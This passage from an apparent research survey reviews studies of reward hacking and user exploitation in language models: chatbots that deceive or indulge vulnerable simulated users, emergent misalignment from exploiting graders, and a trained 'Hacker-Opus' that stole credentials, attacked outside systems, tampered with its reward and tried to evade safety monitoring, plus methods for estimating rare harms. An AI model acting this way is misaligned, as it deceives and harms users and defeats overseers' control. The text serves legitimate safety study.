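The safety examples came from general conversation datasets, not from conversations with exploitable therapy patients, so they could teach the model to behave well in general without contradicting what it had learned about those patients. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not prove it.

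The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every case, and none solved the problem.

In therapy-talk, the filter recognised most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. By the end of training with one filter, that filter was rejecting almost all of the chatbot's conversations. Williams and colleagues think the chatbot extrapolated from the answers that passed the filter. In their explanation, slightly more indulgent answers got better ratings, and training pushed the chatbot further in that direction until it reached answers that the filter would have removed.

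The filter missed the harm in the booking environment, where the chatbot tries to book a ticket or a table, the booking system always fails, and the user cannot see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when there was no filter, but to talk users out of booking when there was one. When one user worried about subtitles at a film festival, it agreed that they could be tiring and suggested a shorter film first. This behavior is harder to detect than a false confirmation, and it happened even though the filter's instructions specifically described hiding errors as deception.

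A filter that fails during training may still be useful afterwards. In therapy-talk and in an environment about political questions, the same kind of filter would have blocked most harmful answers before users saw them.

### Conditional specification gaming across 11 models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) use the term "conditional specification gaming" for when a model exploits the users for whom the reward is wrong and behaves properly with the rest. They trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments adapted from Williams and colleagues. Exploitable users made up half of each training set.

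Therapy-talk keeps its explicit character traits. In the second environment, users ask a general chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, and exploitable users write as if they want approval. In the third, users ask political questions, and exploitable users sound firmly committed to one ideology. The last two environments don't describe the user, so the model has to infer from the writing who is exploitable.

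A separate language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation. The main measure was the average score with exploitable users minus the average score with the others, at the point in training where this gap was largest. A model that treats everyone equally badly has a gap of zero, so the measure reflects targeting rather than general bad behaviour. The scoring model's ranking of 150 answers agreed with the three researchers' ratings about as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

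The effect of model size varied. The correlations below compare rankings, so +1 would mean that larger models always had larger gaps, and −1 would mean that they always had smaller ones.

| Environment | Correlation between model size and gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | −0.84 |
| Advice on a first harmful act | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in therapy-talk and more exploitative in the other two. The first two correlations held up no matter which model was left out. The third is fragile, since leaving out a single model could reduce it to 0.12.

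Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the cause of the reversal by changing the advice environment step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. Larger models became safer only after the researchers also added explicit character traits and removed the differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit signs that a user needs care, but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle ones. In the illustration, a model that detects cues better effectively has a higher r, so being rare protects users less as models improve.

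Safe answers could also earn high ratings from exploitable users, which is another difference from the illustration. For example, simulated users in therapy-talk and the advice environment gave higher ratings to answers that asked them questions. A model that learned to earn high ratings this way had less to gain from harmful answers. In therapy-talk, most of the larger models earned high rewards with little exploitation.

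Existing safety tests were again of little use for predicting the gap. Eshuijs and colleagues compared seven measures of the models' safety with the gaps that later appeared. A sycophancy test predicted the gap well in the advice environment, where models with safer scores exploited less (a correlation of −0.87), but not reliably in the other two environments. Behaviour at the start of training was also a poor predictor. Three models from the same family all began therapy-talk with a gap of zero, but the smallest of them ended with a larger gap than much smaller models did.

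### Whether training ever reinforces a rare answer

Training a model on its own answers can reinforce only the answers it gives at least once. Each model in the 2026 experiments produced 3,000 answers, 1,500 of them to exploitable users. If a model gave exploitable users a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one would appear in training would be about 14 percent. If only 2 percent of users were exploitable, they would receive just 60 answers, and the chance would fall to 0.6 percent. A short training run is therefore unlikely to include a harmful answer when both exploitable users and harmful answers are rare, but their rarity offers much less protection in a long run, because the model produces more answers.

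Once a harmful answer appears, its influence depends on the algorithm. Williams and colleagues used KTO on the best and worst conversations. With 160 conversations, ten count as positive examples. A single harmful answer with a top rating would be one of those ten, so selection would raise its share from 1 in 160 to 1 in 10. Selection can favour rare users in the same way. If 2 percent of users, about three in a pool of 160 conversations, all gave top ratings, they would supply three of the ten positive examples.

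Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They generated five answers per prompt, so 160 answers would cover 32 prompts. If one of those answers was harmful, it would score highest for its prompt, but GRPO would still reinforce the best safe answers to the other 31. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore argue that a model's earlier safety training acts as a buffer under GRPO, because it makes harmful answers too rare to become established.

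They tested part of this argument by training two 7-billion-parameter models that had never had safety training. Both developed large gaps in therapy-talk, similar to those of the smallest chat models, although chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. The protection therefore seems to come from safety training rather than size. But every run used GRPO, so the comparison with KTO is a possible explanation that these experiments didn't test.

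### What a change in the mix of users does

If the share of exploitable users changes from α to β after training, a model that reliably recognises these users behaves like the fixed agent in the two-type model. Total harm is then proportional to β.

If the model is poor at recognizing exploitable users, most of the harm can fall on other people. The chatbot trained on an even mix of the two groups harmed 75 percent of exploitable users and 20 percent of the rest. If 2 percent of users were exploitable in deployment and both rates stayed the same, it would do harm in about 21 percent of conversations. Roughly 93 percent of those harmful conversations would be with users whose ratings had never rewarded harmful answers.

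The cues can also change. For example, the chatbot trained on favourite colours might be deployed to a population in which 25 percent of users like red and 2 percent are exploitable, with no connection between the two. If it harms everyone who likes red and nobody else, it will harm 25 percent of all users and miss three quarters of the exploitable ones. Counting the exploitable users would not reveal this shift.

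If the company keeps training on live ratings, today's β becomes the next round's α. For a chatbot that cannot tell users apart, a modest change in the share of exploitable users may then reverse the best policy. In the illustration, exploiting everyone lowers average reward by 0.05 when 30 percent of users are exploitable and raises it by 0.10 when 40 percent are. Once the share is high enough that exploiting everyone raises average reward, the majority gets harmful answers too.

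### Evidence from real users

The users in both studies were language models following instructions. Williams and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that only a small minority of real people would have to rate answers as the simulated users did. That argument depends on the model being able to recognise those people, and real users do not give it a list of their weaknesses, although long conversations and stored memories may reveal much about them. Some of the situations were also artificial, such as a booking system that never works. The largest model in either study had 27 billion parameters, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to the most capable systems.

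A few careless paid raters should do less damage than a few exploitable users. A model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters on average. Paid raters are therefore like the users in the illustration whom the model cannot tell apart.

Real feedback has produced milder problems of the same kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training versions of Meta's chatbot partly on whether users reacted to a message with a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of messages received one, mostly in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot and personal writing. To train a reward model, the researchers raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 percent of the data, so a reaction from very few conversations was used as a reward in many.

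They then compared three versions in a live test, each on at least a million prompts. Giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. With too much weight on hearts, it began ending messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering its data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

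These findings confirm that approval from real users can make a model less safe, but they do not show that the model learned to identify vulnerable people. Han and colleagues also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. If exploitable users also stay longer, their share of users will grow over time, even if the chatbot's behaviour stays the same.

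A few users can also affect how a model behaves for everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model repeat false claims to all of its users.

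## Do language models carry reward exploitation from training tasks into other tasks?

The chatbots in the previous section learned to exploit some users and treat others well. Language models can similarly misbehave on some tasks and not others. Developers train them on many tasks that a program grades, for example by running tests on code the model has written. Some graders have loopholes, and a model can earn full marks by exploiting one instead of doing the task. This is reward hacking, the first route to failure. A model that learns to do this may or may not also misbehave in ordinary use, where nothing grades it.

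Here the hazardous type is tasks with an exploitable grader, and the other type is ordinary use. The share of exploitable tasks is α in training and β in deployment, and total harm is again βh + (1 − β)g. If exploitation remains confined to exploitable tasks, training raises only h, the rate of harm in those tasks. If it spreads, g, the rate in ordinary use, rises too, and even a small rise matters because most use is ordinary. For example, if β is 2 percent and h is 50 percent, the model does harm in 1 percent of tasks when g is zero and in 5.9 percent when g is 5 percent. In the second case, five sixths of the harm occurs in ordinary use.

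### Broad misconduct in the 2025 study

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

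*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports the same effect from reward hacking. The researchers took a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but was not yet an assistant, and told it about certain loopholes through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that had those loopholes. According to their summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, other bad behaviours appeared "at the exact point" where the model learned to exploit the grader. The model considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors, sabotaged research and pretended to share its trainers' aims.

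The researchers then gave this broadly misaligned model safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misconduct disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the original effect remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

The survey by Wang and colleagues concludes from such results that models that practise shortcuts learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that local exploitation can then grow into deception and evasion of oversight. Later experiments suggest that this growth is less automatic than the survey implies.

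### The graded-task study of August 2026

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were exploitable. They consider the result a plausible picture of a training run without Anthropic's usual efforts to find and prevent reward hacking. In this stage of training, α was apparently close to 1.

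The model, called Hacker-Opus, was tested in simulations based on recent security incidents, including the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the simulations, Hacker-Opus stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one, the instructions put all targets outside the test off limits, but the model attacked another organisation's systems even after describing them as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered a harmful plan and rejected it on ethical grounds, but it still attacked Hugging Face.

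The model would also tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The checkpoint its training started from never made an unauthorised attack. This comparison is good evidence that training on exploitable tasks caused the change in this model.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current episode. According to a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2026), the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot and refused to "go rogue" and escape to the internet.

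Misconduct therefore stayed within tasks that looked graded, but a prompt could make other requests look graded too. According to the commentary, the model would do things it otherwise refused if the prompt said its answer would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Qi and colleagues report that it gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

This makes β hard to measure. The hazardous type includes any task the model treats as graded, even if no one is grading it. A company that counted only tasks that are actually graded might estimate a share close to zero, even if its coding agents worked all day on tasks that resemble graded ones, with tests to pass and a clear measure of success. The study's published summary also describes what the model did more than how often, so it does not give values for h and g.

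Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the real incidents. In its alignment assessment of its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found no single root cause, and its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment that severe.

### What a grading cue changes

A visible grader could affect a model's behavior because it reminds the model of training, or because the model works out what the grader will reward and does that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned two copies of one model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping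 a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

The model was OpenAI's o3 at a late stage of reinforcement learning, without safety training. It broke the promise 87 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent after reading that it rewarded honesty. At an earlier stage the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so what the model read about the grader came to affect its behavior more during training.

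Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B that had been trained in reward hacking. Changing the documents moved its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model.

These results weaken the case for a remedy that worked in games, where adding enough environments that distinguished the proxy goal from the true goal taught the agent the true goal. A model that competently pursues the proxy goal "do whatever the grader rewards" earns full marks in every training task, including any that the designer adds. It behaves like a model with the intended goal when the grader is right, and scores higher than that model when the grader is wrong. No training task could therefore correct it, and Højmark and colleagues conclude that a wider range of training tasks is not enough.

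A different cue had the opposite effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers added short phrases to the standing instructions of a model that had learned to exploit graders. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did. The two findings are compatible if the model responds to cues about what the grader will reward, because a safety test suggests a grader that rewards good conduct and a coding task suggests one that rewards passing. But the study tried this on only two models, and the effects were small.

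### Why the studies disagree

Two teams tried to reproduce the 2025 findings with open models. Golechha and colleagues followed the original design closely, using programming-contest problems with three known loopholes. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, used a more varied set of coding tasks and let the models find the loopholes themselves.

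| Study | Models | Exploitable training tasks | Misconduct beyond reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Pretrained Anthropic model | Anthropic's own coding tasks | Broad and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, 7 to 120 billion parameters | Contest problems, three loopholes | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | Varied coding tasks, many loopholes | Almost none |
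| Qi and colleagues | Opus-class model | 80 production environments | Severe when a grader was in view |

In Golechha and colleagues' study, misbehavior rates varied widely between tests. One of their most misaligned models misbehaved in 12.8 percent of cases overall, but in 65 percent on a test of whether it would frame a colleague. A second training run of the same model had a rate of 39 percent on that test. Both runs stayed below 4 percent on a set of general questions about the model's views and wishes.

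After training, Yudelson and Ivanov's models cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game against a strong program, so exploitation carried over to other scored tasks, though unevenly. The models often stopped after trying their first exploit, even when a better one was available. On tests of character and on the six misalignment tests from the 2025 study, their scores were close to zero or no worse than before training. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks and only a weak tendency to use them.

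A model can also know how to exploit a grader without being inclined to do so. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that researchers fine-tuned on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5 percent.

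One plausible reason for the different results in Anthropic's two studies is that they started with different models. The 2025 model had not yet developed a consistent character as an assistant when it learned to exploit graders, so the new behaviour could spread to everything it did. Hacker-Opus refused harmful requests from ordinary users, which suggests that it had already learned to behave well in conversation and continued to do so. The 2025 model also came to behave better in chat than in other tasks, but it learned reward hacking first and received safety training on chat afterwards. No experiment has yet isolated the effect of the order of training.

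The way a model learns about the loopholes may matter too. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking present it as a single trait, perhaps one with malicious associations, whereas a model that discovers loopholes by itself picks up separate skills. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that texts which only discuss reward hacking can increase or decrease how much a model does it. Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone raised misalignment in two of their four models, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect. But misalignment cannot depend on the documents, because both teams also found it in models that had only read about the loopholes in the prompt.

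Golechha and colleagues expect that training on many different loopholes would force a model to learn a general habit of seeking reward, and so produce more misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov raise the opposite possibility, that a few loopholes repeated many times could teach a model to see itself as a cheat.

Differences between models cannot explain everything, since Yudelson and Ivanov's two models did become broadly misaligned when fine-tuned directly on bad examples. A commenter on their post mentions several unpublished attempts to produce broad misalignment through reward hacking that all failed. If that is right, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

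### How the training prompt describes the exploit

Whether the instructions permit or forbid an exploit can change what else a model learns from using it. In the version of the 2025 experiment whose prompt described the loopholes, the prompt also asked the model not to use them, so a model that exploited the grader was disobeying as well as cheating. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to do it, but misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has begun using it in training Claude. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* states the converse in its title.

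Golechha and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model under each of six versions of the prompt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives the wording of versions with the same names. One asks the model to exploit the grader because this helps developers find weaknesses, and another says that passing the grading script is the only goal. A neutral version makes no judgement. A fourth forbids exploitation, and the strictest adds: "Only dangerously misaligned AIs would ever use egregious reward hacks like these."

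Golechha and colleagues trained six models, all of which learned to exploit the grader, and those with encouraging prompts learned fastest. On two tests, however, models with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misconduct, the reverse of the 2025 result. This could be chance, since there was only one run per prompt. When Yudelson and Ivanov introduced strict prohibitions partway through training, exploitation dropped briefly and then recovered, while misconduct on other tests hardly changed.

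A model trained with instructions that permit misconduct may also misbehave later when a prompt resembles those instructions. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When the same instruction accompanied unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a different experiment, instructions with the opposite meaning sometimes triggered the unwanted behaviour, apparently because they shared words with the original.

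Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why inoculation worked better in the 2025 study. The model in that study trained on its own attempts and wrote out its reasoning, and both features reduced misconduct in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments. Reward hacking may also be less strongly associated with evil than the behaviours they used. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested their model without the training prompt, so their figure applies to deployment without it.

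### Whether more exploit examples mean more exploitation

If exploitation carries over, we might naturally expect more of it as α rises. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with insecure code, which is bad behaviour that models copy from examples, not reward hacking. They mixed the code with harmless conversations in different proportions and trained at least three models on each mixture. They then asked the models general questions, with and without an instruction to put the answer in a code template.

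Without the template, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code. With the template, the rate rose only from 22.3 percent when 20 percent of the training data was insecure code to 25.0 percent when 90 percent was. On some questions, misalignment peaked at a middle share of insecure code and then fell. In a check with six models trained at each of three shares, the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point did not overlap.

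Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, found a much larger reversal. They fine-tuned language models on mixtures of harmless examples and examples of reward hacking, then ran them as agents in a text-based household game. The researchers had added actions to the game that raise the agent's score without completing its task. For Qwen, the model with the most complete results, the reported rates were:

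| Share of reward-hacking examples | Steps recorded | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,786 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 609 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 609 | 0.049 |
| 50% | 609 | 0.450 |
| 100% | 2,709 | 0.019 |

The model trained on an even mix exploited the game over 20 times as often as the one trained only on reward hacking. The researchers also computed an internal signal of reward hacking from the models' activations. This signal was strongest in the model trained only on reward hacking, so a strong internal tendency to reward hack evidently did not guarantee that a model would exploit the game.

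The figure of 0.450 is probably twice the true rate. The paper reports 184 exploit actions in the 7,322 steps of all five Qwen models, but 0.450 of 609 steps would be 274 actions from one model alone. The 0.450 is the sum of the rates the paper lists for two narrower categories of exploit, each 0.225 for the even mix. If both categories contain the same actions, the total for all five models would be about 184, matching the reported count. The reversal remains if every rate is halved, at about 22 percent against 1 percent.

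Other weaknesses are harder to correct. Wilhelm and Kao give no repeated training runs or error bars for these rates, and steps from the same episode are not independent, so the 609 steps provide less information than 609 independent steps would. The pattern also did not appear in their other models. Llama never exploited the game at the three shares reported for it (0, 50 and 100 percent). Falcon exploited it in 4.3 percent of steps after training on harmless examples alone, and never at shares of 10 or 100 percent.

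These results cast doubt on the assumption that h rises steadily with α, though the formula still holds for a fixed agent. A designer who tested Qwen only at the two extremes would have measured exploit rates of 0.3 and 1.9 percent and had no reason to expect a far higher rate in between. This is one unreplicated result in one model, so it does not establish that mixed training data is generally more dangerous. The evidence is stronger for the reversals that Dubiński and colleagues found on individual questions, but the overall rate in their experiments kept rising with the share of bad examples.

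## How do rare hazards distort the harm an experiment reports?

The exploit rates at the end of the previous section are averages over the steps of one game. An average depends on how often the test includes hazards, and it is one of several ways to measure harm. When hazards are rare, the same agent can look safe on one measure and dangerous on another.

### Four measures of harm

Average harm is the share of environments in a given mix in which the agent does harm, which is H in the two-type model. The conditional harm rate, h, counts only hazardous environments. The worst case is the highest probability of harm in any one kind of environment. Finally, there is the chance of at least one harmful event in N uses. If the uses are independent and average harm is p, this chance is

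1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Take the earlier agent with a conditional rate of 80 percent, made up of 90 percent for one kind of hazard and 10 percent for a rarer kind. If it does no harm in ordinary environments, the measures for two different mixes are:

| Measure | 1% of environments hazardous | 0.01% hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| Conditional harm rate | 80% | 80% |
| Worst case | 90% | 90% |
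| Chance of harm in 1,000 uses | 99.97% | 7.7% |

With the first mix, the agent is harmless in 99.2 percent of environments but does harm in 80 percent of the hazardous ones, so a company and a critic could truthfully report very different figures. With the second mix, 1,000 uses would probably cause no harm, but a million would cause about 80 harmful events.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make similar distinctions for language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary at random, so each query has some probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. They found that aggregate risk can be high even when no query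 has a high elicitation probability.

The chance of at least one harmful answer also differs from the expected number of harmful answers. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. A footnote in Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, uses this example and approximates the chance of at least one harmful answer as 1. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance per query and N is the number of queries. It comes to about 63 percent, because some days have several harmful answers and about 37 percent have none. The approximation Np is accurate only when Np is well below 1.

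### What a clean test allows

Suppose a tester runs an agent in 300 environments, drawn at random from the deployment mix, and sees no harm. If the true rate of harm were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is below 5 percent for any p above about 1 percent. The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 percent, which still allows for up to about 10,000 harmful events in a million uses.

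If n tests produce no harm, the upper limit on the probability of harm is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The same calculation gives the number of tests needed to see a rare event. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula log(1 − c)/log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event and c is the desired chance of seeing it at least once. For example, a 95 percent chance of seeing a 1 percent event requires 299 tests.

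*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that learned to stand. The typical version fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the humanoid's entire training. A tester who ran fewer episodes could easily conclude that it never falls.

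An experiment that finds no harm is even weaker evidence about the conditional harm rate. If 1 percent of environments are hazardous, 300 random tests include only about three hazardous ones. Finding no harm in three hazardous tests is compatible with a conditional rate as high as 63 percent. The agent in the table, whose conditional rate is 80 percent, would have a 9 percent chance of causing no harm in any of the 300 tests.

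Even when harm appears, the estimated rate of harm in hazardous environments can be imprecise. Suppose 1,000 random tests include ten hazardous environments, and the agent does harm in eight of them. Average harm across all tests is 0.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.6 percent. The estimated rate in hazardous environments is 80 percent, but its 95 percent interval runs from 49 to 94 percent by the Wilson method, and from 44 to 97 percent by the more conservative Clopper–Pearson method. The other 990 tests do not narrow these intervals because they include no hazardous environments.

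### Testing hazards on purpose

A tester who can create hazardous environments does not have to wait for them to occur. In stratified testing, she measures h and g in separate sets of tests, then uses the deployment share β to calculate H = βh + (1 − β)g.

If hazards make up 1 percent of environments (β) and harm occurs in 80 percent of hazardous tests (h) and no others (g = 0), 1,000 random tests estimate average harm with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, or 35 percent of the true value. Running 500 hazardous tests instead estimates h with a standard error of 1.8 points, or about 2 percent of its value. If the experimenter knows β exactly, the estimate of average harm has the same 2 percent error. Random testing would need about 248,000 tests to match it.

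In practice, she has to check that g, the rate of harm in ordinary environments, is zero, and she can't do that with tests in hazardous ones. If she runs another 500 tests in ordinary environments and sees no harm, g could still be as high as 0.6 percent by the rule of three. At that rate, ordinary environments could cause nearly as much total harm as hazardous ones, because almost all environments are ordinary.

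She also has to estimate β. If she sorts 10,000 randomly chosen uses into hazardous and ordinary ones and finds 100 hazardous uses, her estimate of β has a relative standard error of 10 percent. The error in βh is then also about 10 percent, and ten times as many hazardous tests would barely reduce it. To reduce the error in β to 2 percent, she would need to sort about 250,000 uses.

A mix shift makes this worse, because past use may be a poor guide to future use. If β could be between 0.5 and 5 percent, average harm could be between 0.4 and 4 percent, however precisely she has measured h. Reporting h and g separately is therefore more useful, because readers can then apply their own estimates of β.

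Importance sampling extends this idea to environments that do not fall into two types. The tester samples risky environments more often than they occur in deployment, then weights each result by the environment's probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. If half the tests are hazardous and β is 1 percent, each hazardous test has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. If an agent does harm in 80 percent of these tests, its estimated average harm is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.8 percent, which matches the deployment figure of 0.01 × 0.8. The estimate is unbiased as long as every environment in which the agent might do harm has some chance of being in the test.

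Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling on the humanoid and on a simulated racing car. To decide which starting conditions were risky, they trained a program to predict failures. The final agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the program learned from earlier, weaker versions of the same agents. The table shows typical numbers of episodes:

| Task | Random testing | Guided testing | Saving |
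|---|---|---|---|
| Find one car crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Find one humanoid fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |
| Estimate the crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Estimate the fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The first two savings are medians across five agents. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95 percent of the time. The savings are smaller for estimating a failure rate than for finding a single failure because the tester has to cover every way the agent can fail.

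The method can also compare agents that never fail in random tests. The researchers tested 50 versions of the humanoid, and 36 never fell in random tests, so those tests gave no basis for choosing among the 36. They then used guided testing to select a version that was more than three times as reliable.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this approach works only if the final agent fails in ways similar to its weaker versions. If the predictor overlooks one kind of failure, a limited test will often underestimate the total failure rate. This is a particular concern for proxy failures that appear only when an agent becomes competent. For example, the tree-chopping agent's early episodes would have given little warning that it would later cut down all the trees.

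### Rare answers from language models

Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained language models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. They first took each model's single most likely answer, choosing the most likely word at each step, and then drew 10,000 random answers to every request. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer:

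| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column measures how often at least one answer was harmful, so the 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B is not the chance that a given answer is harmful. For many requests that chance was very small. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on single answers, but Llama was clearly worse after 10,000 samples.

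Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. The results generally matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm.

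The researchers then had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. For the rewording most likely to produce a harmful answer, out of 25, it was 1.5 in a thousand, about 300 million times higher. Even a change in how people usually phrase a request can therefore be a mix shift that a test with only one wording may miss.

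Angell and colleagues also accurately predicted the worst case on new queries from estimates on 30 percent of the reworded requests. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the new queries were different wordings of requests they had already tested. The result is weaker evidence about requests on new subjects.

Other methods can estimate lower probabilities by breaking a rare event into more common steps. For a one-in-a-million event, a program might find six successive stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next. It discards the cases that fail at each stage and continues from those that succeed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this technique to a model's internal activations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a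 related method that devotes more of its samples to partial answers that seem likely to become harmful.

Parulekar and Liu tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering text often found none and gave an estimate of zero. A method that recombined parts of the model's activations tended to overestimate the probability. An overestimate may be preferable when missing a failure would be catastrophic, but it can also lead auditors to investigate the wrong problems. These experiments estimated the probability of a single word or word fragment in models with at most four layers, so they differ greatly from tests of harmful behaviour in large systems.

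### Forecasting a larger deployment

Jones and colleagues addressed a different problem, in which a developer can test only hundreds or thousands of queries but expects far more in deployment. Their method uses how likely the riskiest test queries are to elicit harmful behavior to forecast how likely even rarer queries are to do so.

Each elicitation probability p has a score, −ln(−ln p). Under fairly general conditions, the score of the riskiest query in n rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of n. Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.06 percent, and the riskiest 0.1 percent have probabilities of at least 1.1 percent. These thresholds have scores of about −2 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 whenever n grows tenfold. The forecast score for the riskiest query in 100,000 is therefore −0.5, or a probability of 19 percent, and a developer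 who tested 1,000 queries might never have seen one nearly that dangerous.

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test set. In their main experiment, the queries asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

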